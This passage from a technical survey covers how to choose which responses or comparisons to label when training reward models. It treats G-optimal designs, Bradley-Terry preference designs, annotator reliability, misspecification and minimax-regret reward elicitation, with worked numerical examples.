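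They also extend the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem to the case where annotators score several answers to a question at once. The design then assigns shares to whole questions, and the optimal one keeps the sum of the prediction variances over each question's answers at or below d.

Realistic numbers of features require more labels. The small GPT-2, for example, has 768 features. For a pool of 10,000 prompts with 20 responses each, unit noise and an error of 0.1, the formula gives about 2.4 million labels, or 12 per response. Estimating each response separately would take 636 million, so the linear model reduces the number by a factor of 260, but few teams could afford even 2.4 million. If an error of 0.5 is acceptable, about 98,000 labels are enough.

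### From prediction error to regret

Suppose every predicted reward is within e of the true one, and the system makes a single choice. Let a* be the best response to a prompt and â the response with the highest predicted reward. Then

r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − e ≥ r̂(a*) − e ≥ r(a*) − 2e.

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because the optimizer chose â. Regret is at most 2e on every prompt, and so also on average. The factor of 2 is necessary because if the model's estimate is e too low for the best response and e too high for another, the optimizer can choose the other even though it is 2e worse. In the example, 1,750 well-placed labels therefore keep regret below 0.2 with 95% probability.

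The argument extends to many steps. A policy's occupancy measure sums to one, so a reward error of at most e on every state-action pair changes the policy's estimated average reward per step by at most e. Regret is again at most 2e in average reward per step, or 2e/(1 − γ) in discounted total reward.

A sharper version works with the policy features φ(π) that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use to write a policy's value as ⟨θ, φ(π)⟩. After multiplication by 1 − γ, these are the average of the pairs' feature vectors, weighted by occupancy. The Cauchy-Schwarz argument of the previous section then rules out a policy with regret R whenever

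R² > v(φ(π) − φ(π*)) · MSE.

If every pair has its own coordinate, S is a diagonal matrix of label shares and v(φ(π) − φ(π*)) equals the earlier quantity K.

The ellipsoid gives the coverage bound because an average of points inside an ellipsoid also lies inside it. Under a G-optimal design, every policy's features therefore have a prediction variance of at most d, and the difference between two policies' features has a variance of at most 4d. Once the mean squared error falls below ε²/(4d), the design excludes every policy with regret above ε. Since the expected error is dσ²/n, reaching that threshold takes on the order of 4d²σ²/ε² labels, regardless of the number of pairs or policies.

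Keeping average regret low does not always require protecting every pair. Suppose each of the 1,000 candidates answers a different prompt, all prompts are equally common, and the only alternative on each prompt is a refusal with features (0,0). No policy's average features can exceed (0.99, 0.01), so the worst policy variance is 1 under uniform labelling and 1.96 under the half-and-half design. But if the optimizer can produce the rare kind of response on any prompt, some policy has average features (0,1), and the worst variance becomes 100 under uniform labelling and 2 under the half-and-half design. So the half-and-half design is better only if the optimizer can make the rare response common. Training a language model against a reward model can make rare responses common, as happened with wrong answers in the trivia experiment.

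When people score whole trajectories, the candidates are trajectories, and the theorem applies to their summed features. Listing every trajectory is usually impossible, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that searching over policies for the largest variance is computationally intractable in general.

### Computing the shares

Because the logarithm of the determinant is concave, a program can climb towards its maximum without getting stuck on a lower peak. The standard method is the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. It starts from any design that spans all d dimensions, computes the prediction variance of every candidate, and finds the candidate with the largest. It then moves a share γ of the labels to that candidate and scales down all the others by 1 − γ. If the largest variance is v, the share that raises the determinant most is

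γ = (v/d − 1) / (v − 1).

The program repeats these steps until the largest variance is close enough to d.

In the example, d = 2 and uniform labelling gives v = 100, so γ = 49/99, or about 49.5%. The algorithm moves this share of the labels to one of the ten rare candidates. The rare group's original 1% shrinks to about 0.5%, so the group now has exactly half of the labels and the design is optimal after one step. Real pools take many steps because each move changes the variance of every other candidate.

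The team can use the difference between the largest variance and d to decide when to stop optimizing the design. *Beyond Averaging in John Ellipsoid Approximation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this difference with the Frank-Wolfe gap, a standard upper limit on how far a solution is from the optimum. According to the paper, a method from 1996 needs on the order of d/ε steps to bring the largest variance within a factor 1 + ε of d. Work beginning in 2019 reduced this to log(k/d)/ε, and later papers reduced the computation per step without improving the dependence on ε.

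Li and colleagues show that the 1/ε arises because these newer methods return the average of all the designs they pass through. On a small example with four candidates in two dimensions, the gap of this average shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps, while the gap of the last design shrinks exponentially. Their own algorithm returns the last design. If the optimal design satisfies a non-degeneracy condition, the algorithm needs on the order of d²·log log(1/ε) computations of the variances after a set-up phase whose length depends on the features but not on ε.

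Such precision has little value for labelling. The number of labels needed is proportional to the worst variance, so a design that is 10% above the optimum needs 10% more labels. The size of the pool is a bigger obstacle, because each Frank-Wolfe step examines every candidate. In *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) handle pools of billions of possible questions by searching only a random sample at each step. They also prefer Frank-Wolfe to ordinary gradient methods because each step adds at most one new candidate, which keeps the design concentrated on a few questions.

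### Whole labels

The optimal shares rarely correspond to whole numbers of labels. The simplest fix is to round every non-zero count up. Mukherjee and colleagues note that this adds at most d(d+1)/2 labels. In the example, the two groups need 876.4 labels each and get 877. With d = 768 features, rounding up could add as many as 295,296 labels.

A slightly worse design on fewer candidates avoids most of the extra labels that come from rounding up. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) uses a design whose worst variance is at most 2d and which labels at most 4d·log log d + 16 candidates. For d = 768 features, that is about 5,800 candidates, so rounding up adds at most about 5,800 labels. However, the main budget may double.

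Allen-Zhu and colleagues keep the budget fixed. Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary selection of n labels and repeatedly swaps one chosen candidate for another. The goal is a whole-number design whose matrix is nearly as large as the fractional design's in every direction, which makes it nearly as good on all the criteria above. With a budget of at least 5d/ε² labels, for ε up to 1/3, rounding raises any of these criteria by a factor of at most 1 + 6ε. By this formula, keeping the increase within a factor of two takes 180 labels per feature. The researchers didn't try to improve the constants, and in their experiments the algorithm worked with as few as 1.2 labels per feature. Finding the best whole-number design is NP-hard for most of the criteria.

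Their algorithm can also limit how often the team labels the same candidate. The optimal design in the example puts 877 labels on ten rare responses, or about 88 on each. The variance formula treats these as 88 independent measurements, but if most annotators share a misconception about a response, asking more of them doesn't remove the error. With a limit of one label per response, the rare group would get ten labels and a standard error of 0.32. The team would then do better to generate more rare responses than to relabel the same ten.

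### When the linear model is wrong

So far the true reward has been exactly linear in the features. Suppose instead that it differs from the best linear function by up to m on each candidate. Lattimore and colleagues derive how far this misfit can spread. With the noise removed, the least-squares prediction at z differs from the linear part of the true reward by

Σ ρ(x) · Δ(x) · zᵀS⁻¹x,

where Δ(x) is the misfit at x and is never larger than m in size. The sum is therefore at most m·Σ ρ(x)|zᵀS⁻¹x|. An average of absolute values is never more than the root of the average square, which gives m·√v(z). The misfit at z itself can add another m, so the total error is at most m(1 + √g) and the regret at most 2m(1 + √g).

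Good coverage thus limits the error from misfit as well as from noise. In the pool of 1,000 candidates, the bound on the amplification √g is 10 for uniform labelling and 1.4 for the optimal design. The actual amplification is below both bounds because no candidate combines the two features. Each group's prediction is the average of its own labels, so the error from misfit is no larger than the misfit itself.

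A model does amplify misfit when it extrapolates. Suppose the model has a single feature, all the labels fall on responses with a feature value of 0.1, and the optimizer can produce a response with a value of 1. The variance at 1 is then 100. If the labelled rewards are m too high for the linear model, the estimated weight is too high by m/0.1, and the prediction at 1 is off by 10m. The optimal design would put all the labels on the response with value 1, where the misfit isn't amplified.

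More labels don't help with this kind of error. They shrink the noise, but the estimate settles on the wrong weights.

Under the optimal design the amplification is still up to √d, and Lattimore and colleagues prove that no method can do much better for every set of features. Their proof adapts an earlier construction by Du and colleagues. A d-dimensional space can hold exponentially many unit vectors that are almost at right angles to each other. Give each action one of these vectors, and let one secret action have reward 1 and all the others reward 0. The linear model whose weights equal the secret action's features predicts 1 for that action and nearly 0 for the rest, so the misfit is small. But a label on any other action is 0, which only rules out that action. On average the learner has to try half the actions, even if the labels have no noise and it chooses each query after seeing the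 earlier answers.

For some sets of d features, if the misfit is m, guaranteeing a regret below δ takes at least ½·exp((d − 1)/8 · (m/δ)²) queries. With 768 features, guaranteeing a regret below 2m can take about 13 billion queries, but at 10m this lower bound is no longer restrictive. Labels on about 5,800 candidates, with noise averaged out, guarantee a regret of at most about 80m. On a scale from 0 to 1, a misfit of 0.01 therefore guarantees only that regret is at most about 0.8. Both results put the threshold below which a regret guarantee can require too many queries on the order of m√d, but they leave a wide range of possible values for a given number of features.

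These are worst cases over possible features, and many feature sets, such as the orthogonal ones in the example, behave better. A test on held-out labels can't show which case applies. Lattimore and colleagues point out that a learner's average squared error on the distribution it sampled from is of order d/n + m², with no factor of d on the misfit. A reward model can pass that test and still have a much larger error at the point the optimizer finds.

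### Features that a network learns

A team can compute a design from the original network's features, but the guarantee then applies to a linear model on those features, not to the trained network. Training can separate responses that originally had similar features. In the example, the optimal design may spend half of all labels on a single common response, since the original features make the 990 common responses interchangeable. If the network later learns to tell polite answers from rude ones among them, the labels contain no information about that difference.

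A sparse design also makes it hard to tell when the linear model is wrong. With two weights to estimate and labels on only two distinct feature vectors, least squares reproduces each vector's average label exactly, however wrong the model is elsewhere. The misfit m is the largest gap over all candidates, so the team would have to check candidates outside the design to detect it. The team can do some of this checking without extra labels. Spreading the common group's 877 labels over its 990 members leaves S unchanged and would show whether responses with the same features deserve the same reward.

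The optimizer may also go outside the pool, since a policy in training writes new responses. The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem bounds the prediction variance only for the candidates the team listed. A new response with features (0,3) would have a prediction variance of 18 under the half-and-half design, nine times the bound for the pool, and the misfit there could be larger than anywhere the team had looked.

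## How does the design change when people compare instead of score?

A comparison records which of two responses a person prefers, but not by how much. The design now assigns labels to pairs of responses, and some pairs reveal far less than others because almost everyone gives the same answer.

### From features to feature differences

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person who sees responses a and a′ to the prompt x prefers a with probability

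σ(r(x,a) − r(x,a′)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

If the reward is linear, the gap between the two rewards is ⟨θ, z⟩, where z = φ(x,a) − φ(x,a′) is the difference between the two feature vectors. Let y be 1 if the person prefers a and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of n answers is

Σ [ y_i · log σ(⟨θ, z_i⟩) + (1 − y_i) · log(1 − σ(⟨θ, z_i⟩)) ],

and the fitted weights are those that maximize it. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as logistic regression on feature differences. A design therefore assigns shares of the labels to difference vectors.

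Comparisons can't reveal anything that cancels in z. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt doesn't change any answer, and if a feature depends only on the prompt, comparisons can't reveal its weight. A common remedy is to require the weights to sum to zero. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that this isn't always enough. In their example, two of three features depend only on the prompt, and one constraint can't determine two missing weights.

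Comparing responses to the same prompt reveals the gaps between their rewards, but not the rewards themselves. In one-step problems the gaps are enough, because regret depends only on them. If every estimated gap is within e of the true one, the optimizer's choice is at most e worse than the best response. In multi-step tasks the gaps may not be enough, because a policy also affects which states it reaches, and comparing actions within a state doesn't show which state is better. Comparing whole trajectories can show this.

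### How much one answer reveals

Fisher information measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves around the true weights. The sharper the curve, the more precisely the answers determine θ. For one answer with gap u = ⟨θ, z⟩, the first derivative of the log-likelihood is (y − σ(u)) · z. Differentiating again gives −σ′(u) · z zᵀ, which no longer depends on the answer. The information in one comparison is therefore

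w(u) · z zᵀ, where w(u) = σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)).

A design ρ has the information matrix M = Σ ρ(z) · w(⟨θ, z⟩) · z zᵀ. M differs from the previous section's design matrix S only in using feature differences z and weighting each one by w, the slope of the logistic function at the gap ⟨θ, z⟩. This slope is also the variance of the answer. When the number of labels n is large, the variance of the estimated gap for z is about zᵀM⁻¹z / n.

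| Reward gap | Chance of preferring the better response | Weight w | 1/w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,000 |

When the gap is 5, a hundred answers usually include at most one or two dissents, and only their number can distinguish a gap of 5 from one of 6.

Theorists use κ to denote the largest value of 1/w over all candidate comparisons and all weight vectors they consider possible. Since 1/w(u) = e^u + 2 + e^(−u), κ grows exponentially with the largest gap.

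### What κ costs

No weight is below 1/κ, so M is at least S/κ in every direction. A G-optimal design for the difference vectors keeps zᵀS⁻¹z at or below d, which keeps the variance of every estimated gap at or below about κd/n. In effect, κ replaces the noise variance in the earlier formula for the number of labels:

n ≈ 2κ · d · log(2k/δ) / e².

For 768 features, a pool of 1.9 million candidate comparisons, a regret of at most 0.5 and 95% confidence, this gives about 1.1 million comparisons if no gap exceeds 2, and about 17 million if gaps can reach 5. Both figures assume enough data for the large-sample variance formula to hold.

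This is often too pessimistic, because when the gap is large, a few answers are enough to identify the better response, even though measuring the gap takes many. If the gap is 5, the majority of three answers picks the better response more than 99.9% of the time, while estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 600 answers. The penalty from κ is real when the model has to use lopsided comparisons elsewhere to infer a small gap that nobody labelled.

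Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) note in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that κ appears only in a lower-order term in the best results for logistic bandits, where a learner tries to get as many favourable yes-or-no outcomes as possible. Those results measure loss as a difference in probability, and a large error in reward causes only a small error in probability where the logistic curve is flat. Das and colleagues believe that a factor of √κ is unavoidable when regret is measured in reward, but they don't prove it.

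Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim to order every pair in the pool correctly, and they use the actual slope at each comparison instead of the smallest one. The inverse of the smallest slope appears explicitly only in the length of a warm-up phase, which doesn't grow as the closest pairs become harder to separate. The main term in their bound is within a constant factor of a lower bound that applies to every method, but that factor is one eighth of the inverse slope (1/w) at the largest gap, or about 19 for a gap of 5.

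### Designs fixed before the first answer

Mukherjee and colleagues let annotators rank all K answers to a question. They use the Plackett-Luce model, in which a person chooses an answer as best with probability proportional to e raised to its reward, then chooses among the remaining answers in the same way until all are ranked. With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

Each question i has a matrix A_i whose columns are the K(K − 1)/2 feature differences between its K answers. The design matrix is S = Σ ρ(i) · A_i A_iᵀ, and trace(A_iᵀ S⁻¹ A_i) is the sum of the prediction variances of all the differences within question i. The matrix version of the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, which the previous section described for scored answers, also applies to these differences. The design that maximizes the determinant of S also minimizes the largest of these sums, and that minimum is d. With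 K = 5, the ten variances for each question therefore add up to at most d under this design.

Their method leaves out the logistic weights, samples questions from this design and fits θ once at the end. For every question, the sum of the squared errors in its gaps is at most of order K⁶(d² + d · log(1/δ))/n. Raising K from two answers to five multiplies this bound by 244, although a longer ranking contains more information. Mukherjee and colleagues say the dependence on K may not be tight, and in their simulations longer lists made the problem slightly easier.

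One experiment used 2,000 questions with five answers each from Nectar, a dataset of ranked chatbot answers, and reduced each question-answer pair to 100 features. After 150 rankings, the design made as few ordering errors as the best competing method did after 500. Another experiment used 2,000 questions from Anthropic's preference data, with two answers each and 36 features. There the design needed 300 comparisons to match what uniform sampling and two other methods achieved with 1,000. In both experiments, a Plackett-Luce model fitted to the real data generated the rankings and comparisons, so the results don't show how well the design works when people's judgments don't follow that model.

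Scheid and colleagues focus on choosing one good response per prompt. They list the feature differences between responses to the same prompt, use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm to find a nearly optimal design, and send the selected comparisons to annotators in one batch. They then fit the weights by maximum likelihood, restrict them to length at most 1, and pick the response with the highest predicted reward for each prompt. The design favours dissimilar responses because two responses with nearly the same features have a short difference vector, which makes them a poor comparison even if both are excellent.

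After T ≥ d² comparisons, the expected regret on the worst prompt is at most of order d/√T, up to a logarithm. For any method, some problem has a regret of at least d · e⁻⁵/(4√T), so no method can improve on the rate in general. However, the constants in the two bounds are far apart. At T = d², the lower bound is 0.0017 and the upper bound is above 30, while the regret can never exceed 2 because all the feature vectors and the weight vector have length at most 1. With 768 features, the upper bound falls below 2 only after about two billion comparisons. The result justifies the choice of design, but the bounds are too loose to determine how many labels to collect.

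This guarantee requires knowing the whole pool in advance. Scheid and colleagues also consider prompts that arrive one at a time, with the team choosing one pair from each. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee that the worst-prompt regret shrinks to zero in this setting, because an unfavourable sequence of prompts can leave out the comparisons that matter.

### Choosing each comparison from earlier answers

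Das and colleagues begin with an example of how badly uniform sampling can do. Each of N prompts has two responses. The feature difference between the better and the worse response is (1, 0) for every prompt except one, where it is (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights are α · (1/2, √3/2), so the reward gap is α/2 on every prompt. If no labels fall on the exceptional prompt and every label favours the better response, maximum likelihood with weights of length at most α gives (α, 0). The model then chooses the better response on every other prompt, but its predicted gap on the exceptional one is −α/2, so it chooses the worse response there.

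With 10,000 prompts, 100 uniformly sampled labels and α chosen as in their proof, this happens at least 98% of the time and gives a regret of about 9.2 on the odd prompt. If prompts are equally common in use, the average regret is only about 0.0009, so the example counts against uniform sampling only when rare prompts matter.

The algorithm, active preference optimization, computes the information matrix from the comparisons so far, using the current estimate of θ for the weights. It searches all prompts and pairs of responses for the pair whose gap has the largest variance under that matrix, collects a comparison for that pair, and refits the model. The final policy uses the average of all the estimates. Its worst-prompt regret is at most of order d · √(κ/T), ignoring logarithms and a factor for the length of θ, so the number of labels needed for a given regret grows in proportion to κ.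 In an earlier guarantee that the paper uses for comparison, regret grows in proportion to κ, so the number of labels grows with κ². With κ = 150, that is a factor of 22,500 instead of 150.

The experiments used a simplified algorithm that selects comparisons in batches and drops the logistic weights, because the unweighted matrix takes less computation to update. The first test used GPT-2 and film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of human annotators. A reward model trained on the 5% of 5,000 comparisons that the algorithm chose was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. A policy trained with 10% chosen by the algorithm won 60% of its matches against one trained with a random 40%.

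The second test used Google's Gemma 2B and Anthropic's dialogue data, and treated another reward model's scores as the true rewards. With 2,000 labels for each method, the policy trained on the selected comparisons again won 60% of the time. Das and colleagues had deliberately filled this training set with close pairs, which made selection more important. These results are from 2024, and a later test on human ratings was much less favourable.

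### Choosing the annotator as well

Annotators differ in reliability, and pooling their answers distorts the rewards. Suppose half the annotators choose at random and the other half follow the Bradley-Terry model with all gaps doubled. At most 75% of answers then favour the better response, however large the true gap is, so the fitted gap never exceeds log 3, or about 1.1. The fitted gaps also aren't additive. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's and B's is 1 higher than C's, the gaps fitted from direct comparisons are 0.80 between A and B, 0.80 between B and C, and only 1.05 between A and C.

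Liu and colleagues give each annotator a reliability β for each type of question and model the chance of preferring the first response as σ(β · ⟨θ, z⟩). An annotator with β = 0 answers at random. The information in one answer becomes w · z zᵀ, where w = β² · σ′(βu) and u is the reward gap. Their algorithm chooses the combination of comparison and annotator that most increases the determinant of the information matrix H. Adding one answer multiplies that determinant by 1 + w · zᵀH⁻¹z, so the algorithm only has to compute w · zᵀH⁻¹z for each combination.

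Active preference optimization uses zᵀH⁻¹z without the factor w for the new comparison, so it can choose a pair with an uncertain gap even when the answer is nearly certain.

Liu and colleagues prove that the most reliable annotator isn't always the most informative one, because a less reliable annotator's occasional mistakes help measure the size of the gap between two responses. For a given gap u, an annotator with reliability β provides the most information when βu is about 2.4, where people choose the better response about 92% of the time. If the gap is 5, the best reliability is about 0.48, and an annotator with β = 2 provides 1/97 as much information.

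They conclude that a team should sometimes include people other than lawyers when comparing answers to legal questions. The theorem supports this less than it seems to, because it concerns only the precision of the estimated weights. In the model, all annotators share the same θ, so a non-lawyer adds noise, not a different point of view. A more reliable annotator is always at least as informative about which of two responses is better.

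As the number of labels grows, the estimate becomes as precise as it would be under the best design chosen with θ already known. Liu and colleagues then choose policies pessimistically, picking the one whose lowest value over all weights consistent with the answers is highest, and prove that its average regret shrinks as 1/√T up to logarithmic factors. The theory assumes the team knows every annotator's reliability. In practice the team has to estimate it from earlier answers, but moderate errors in these estimates did little harm in simulations.

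### Can a design ignore the logistic weight?

Liu and colleagues say that the designs of Mukherjee, Scheid and their colleagues aren't guaranteed to be optimal because they leave out the logistic weight. Mukherjee and colleagues left it out deliberately because it depends on θ, which is unknown before labelling. They instead optimize a lower bound on the information that holds for every θ they allow.

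Ignoring the weights multiplies the number of labels needed to bound every gap's error by at most κ/4. This is because all the weights lie between 1/κ and 1/4, so the best unweighted design has a worst variance of at most κd, while no design can get below 4d, even with perfect knowledge of θ. The factor κ/4 is 2.4 if no gap exceeds 2, which holds under the assumptions that Mukherjee et al. and Scheid et al. make about the lengths of the vectors. It is 38 if gaps can reach 5, and about 5,500 if they can reach 10.

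Unweighted designs are especially likely to choose comparisons with large gaps because they favor long difference vectors. Suppose there is only one feature and the pool contains differences of every length up to some maximum. An unweighted design puts all the labels on the longest difference, but the most informative comparison is the one with a gap of about 2.4, or the longest one if no gap is that large. If the largest gap is 2, both are the same comparison. If it is 5, the unweighted design needs 2.6 times as many labels as a design that uses the most informative comparison, and if it is 10, it needs 97 times as many.

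Many real comparisons may be close enough that the weight makes little difference. Two members of Banerjee and colleagues' team agreed on only 60% of summary pairs, which is the rate the Bradley-Terry model predicts if every gap is about 1. The weight at that gap is 0.20, not far below the maximum of 0.25.

Using the weights also requires an estimate of θ, and a poor estimate can make the design worse. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on simulated comparisons with 36 features and a budget of 500 labels. The largest prediction error was 15.8 for their unweighted design and 9.2 for a weighted design that used the true θ. When they estimated θ from the first 100 labels and used the estimate to design the rest, the error rose to 100.4. With 400 labels used for the estimate, it was 19.8, still above the unweighted design. The designs differed much less in the number of pairs they ordered wrongly,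 and with 300 or 400 initial labels the weighted design matched the unweighted one on that measure.

Theoretical guarantees for weighted designs can require even longer warm-ups. For 36 features and 2,000 candidate comparisons with no gap above 2, Zhao and Jun's formula gives a warm-up of about 90 million labels. They also propose a greedy method that skips the warm-up and chooses comparisons whose order is still uncertain.

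Liu and colleagues update the weights throughout labelling instead of once, and compared the approaches in two settings. The first was a simulation with five features, 20 annotators and 1,000 labels. The second used 5,000 labels, 3,072 features from Gemma 7B, and 42,306 comparisons that they built from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. They used each reward model to choose among two to four responses per question and recorded the average human rating of the chosen responses. The table gives the results for batches of 50.

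| How the method chooses comparisons | How it chooses annotators | Simulation: error in the weights | PRISM: average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted design | By information | 1.29 | 69.7 |
| Weighted design | At random | 1.34 | 68.4 |
| Unweighted design | At random | 2.11 | 68.8 |
| Active preference optimization | At random | 1.75 | 66.2 |
| At random | By information | 2.11 | 69.3 |
| At random | At random | 2.96 | 68.7 |

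The second and third rows come closest to isolating the weight's effect. The weight helped considerably in the simulation but not on the human ratings, where neither design clearly beat random selection. Liu and colleagues also measured accuracy on nine other test sets at two batch sizes, and the weighted design with random annotators beat the unweighted one in only seven of those 18 cases. On PRISM, most of the improvement came from choosing annotators.

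Batching may partly explain the weak results. All these methods fill a batch with the highest-scoring comparisons before updating the matrix, so a batch can contain many near-duplicates. In the simulation, the unweighted design's error was 1.84 when it chose comparisons one at a time and 2.11 in batches of 50. But choosing one at a time is slow. Liu and colleagues' full method took about 1,000 seconds that way and 28 seconds in batches of 50.

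The unweighted design is the sensible choice for the first batch, when nobody has an estimate of θ. Later batches can use the weights, mainly to avoid pairs with obvious answers. This matters most in pools that mix very good and very bad responses.

### Answers that don't fit the model

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one number per response explains every comparison. Zhao and Jun's framework allows other curves in place of the logistic function, such as the normal distribution function. Using a different curve changes the weights but still assumes one number per response.

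Sometimes no set of rewards can reproduce a group's comparisons, even when each person is consistent. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

The design now determines which rewards the estimates approach, whereas with a correct model it affects only how quickly they approach the true rewards. If the team collects all three comparisons equally often, the model gives the responses equal rewards. If it compares only A with B and B with C, the model fits both results perfectly, ranks A first and predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only a third do. As with a wrong linear model, a sparse design may leave out the comparison that would expose the problem, so a team should reserve some labels for comparisons whose answers the fitted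 model already predicts.

Choosing annotators by reliability can make disagreement harder to see. Liu and colleagues' model uses one θ for all annotators and doesn't allow negative reliability. If a minority consistently prefers what the majority rejects, the best-fitting reliability for its members is close to zero, the same as for people who answer at random. The algorithm would then stop asking them, and the learned reward would reflect only the majority.

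Regret also loses its meaning when there is no consistent order. Das and colleagues measure it against the response that beats every other in direct comparisons, and the example with three groups has no such response.

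## Can labels be concentrated where mistakes are costly?

The designs so far spread labels so that no candidate's reward, or reward gap, stays too uncertain, but much of that certainty is unnecessary. After collecting some labels, a team can work out which rewards are still possible, how much each policy could lose under them, and which further labels could reduce that loss. It can then collect only those labels and leave everything else uncertain.

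### Minimax regret

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, describe a team's knowledge by an interval for each state-action pair, with a lower and an upper bound on its reward. Any choice of one value from each interval is a possible reward function. A policy's maximum regret is the most it could lose to a rival policy under any of these functions:

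MR(π) = max over r and π′ of ⟨μ_π′ − μ_π, r⟩.

Minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any policy achieves. When it falls below the tolerance, the team can stop labelling and use the policy that achieves it.

In the three-action example, suppose the reward of A lies between 0.8 and 1.2, that of B between 0.7 and 1.1, and that of C between −0.5 and 0.5. Always choosing A could lose up to 0.3, if A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 1.1. Always choosing B could lose up to 0.5. A policy that chooses A 62.5% of the time and B otherwise loses at most 0.19, so with a tolerance of 0.2 the team already has an acceptable policy. The interval for C is the widest, but narrowing it wouldn't help, because C can't be better than A or B.

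The maximin rule, a more familiar way to be cautious, picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. Suppose one action is worth exactly 0.5 and another is worth between 0.45 and 10. Maximin picks the first, which has a maximum regret of 9.5, even though the second has a maximum regret of only 0.05.

The minimax policy is the solution to a linear program with infinitely many constraints, one for each combination of a possible reward function and a rival policy. Regan and Boutilier solve it by constraint generation, which starts with a short list of combinations and adds to it. One program finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret over the list. A second program finds the reward function and rival policy that give this policy its largest regret. If that regret exceeds the maximum from the first program, the method adds the new combination to the list and runs both programs again.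 Otherwise the policy is minimax optimal.

If the procedure in the example starts with the policy that always chooses A, the second program finds the possible loss of 0.3 to B. Always choosing B loses nothing against that one combination, so the first program switches to B. The second program then finds the possible loss of 0.5 to A. With both combinations on the list, the first program returns the mixture of A and B. The second program finds no combination that is worse for this mixture, so the procedure stops.

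The second program takes more computation because it has a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair, and computing minimax regret exactly is NP-hard. Regan and Boutilier also tried a relaxation that allows fractional values for these variables. Its average error in minimax regret was well under 10%. But the relaxation can miss the worst case, so it gives only a lower bound on minimax regret and can't prove that a policy is good enough.

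### The current-solution rule

The queries in this method are yes-or-no questions of the form "is r(s,a) at least b?", with b at the midpoint of the interval, so either answer halves it. A simple rule would always halve the longest interval. The current-solution rule instead picks the pair with the largest value of

Δ(s,a) · max{μ_π(s,a), μ_π′(s,a)},

where Δ is the length of the interval, π is the current minimax policy and π′ is the rival to which it could lose most. A pair that neither policy visits scores zero, however uncertain its reward.

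In the example, a team that halves the longest interval asks about C, and neither answer changes the minimax regret of 0.19. Under the current-solution rule, the team asks about A or B. If it learns that A is worth at least 1.0, the minimax regret drops to about 0.08.

Regan and Boutilier tested both rules on 20 random problems, each with ten states and five actions, or 50 state-action pairs. With the current-solution rule, minimax regret reached zero after fewer than 100 queries on average, which proves that the policy is optimal. Nearly optimal policies appeared before the fiftieth query, so a large share of the queries went into proving optimality. At the end, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length. The other rule, which halves the longest interval, reduced the total to 15.6% but lowered regret more slowly. The current-solution rule never queried most pairs and queried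 a few up to eight times.

A larger test, with 90 states and 10 actions, involved allocating computing resources between two servers. The rule selected an average of 106.5 of the 900 pairs (12%) to ask about, and minimax regret fell almost to zero within 200 queries. When applied to maximin policies, the same rule selected 68% of the pairs. Because this test used the relaxation, its minimax figures don't prove a bound on regret, but regret under the true reward also fell almost to zero. The reward was also known to be the sum of the servers' utilities minus a penalty for moving resources, so one answer could inform many pairs.

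The method assumes that the team knows the dynamics and that every answer is correct. A wrong answer can't be undone, because it leaves the true reward outside its interval and later answers only shrink the interval. If people answered 1% of questions wrongly, 100 answers would all be correct only 37% of the time. The questions also get harder as the interval shrinks. By the eighth question about a pair, the interval is 1/128 of its original length, and a person has to say which half contains the reward. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work. They also warn that people may confuse a state's immediate reward with the value of what it leads to, which would cause systematic errors.

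### Comparisons with the largest possible regret

*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) applies a similar idea to robots that learn from comparisons. A person sees two paths and picks the better one. The cost of a path is a weighted sum of its features, and the robot has to learn the weights well enough to choose a good path.

Different weights often lead to the same path. Suppose a robot has three routes through a factory, and each route's penalty is its time in minutes plus w times its distance in metres through a restricted area.

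| Route | Minutes | Metres in the restricted area | Cheapest when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 10 | 0 | above 2 |
| Middle | 6 | 2 | between 0.25 and 2 |
| Short | 5 | 6 | below 0.25 |

Once the robot knows that w is above 2, it behaves the same whether w is 3 or 30. More generally, when the reward is linear, the weights that keep a given policy optimal form an intersection of half-spaces, a result that *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits to Ng and Russell. The behaviour is the same everywhere inside that region. In a driving simulation, Wilde and colleagues drew 3,000 random weight vectors and found that the errors in the weights were spread evenly, while the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values.

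Their method starts with a sample of possible weights and computes the best path for each. For two weight vectors w and w′ with best paths P and P′, the score is

c(P, w′)/c(P′, w′) + c(P′, w)/c(P, w),

where c(P, w) is the cost of path P under weights w. Each ratio shows how much more the wrong path would cost. The method multiplies the score by the probability of each weight vector given the answers so far, and shows the person the two paths with the highest result.

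If w is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 3, comparing the long and short routes scores 4.3, and each of the other two comparisons scores about 2.5. A score of 2 would mean no loss. The robot therefore asks the person to compare the long and short routes first. If the person prefers the long route, w must be above 0.83, which eliminates the short route. Comparing the long and middle routes then settles the choice.

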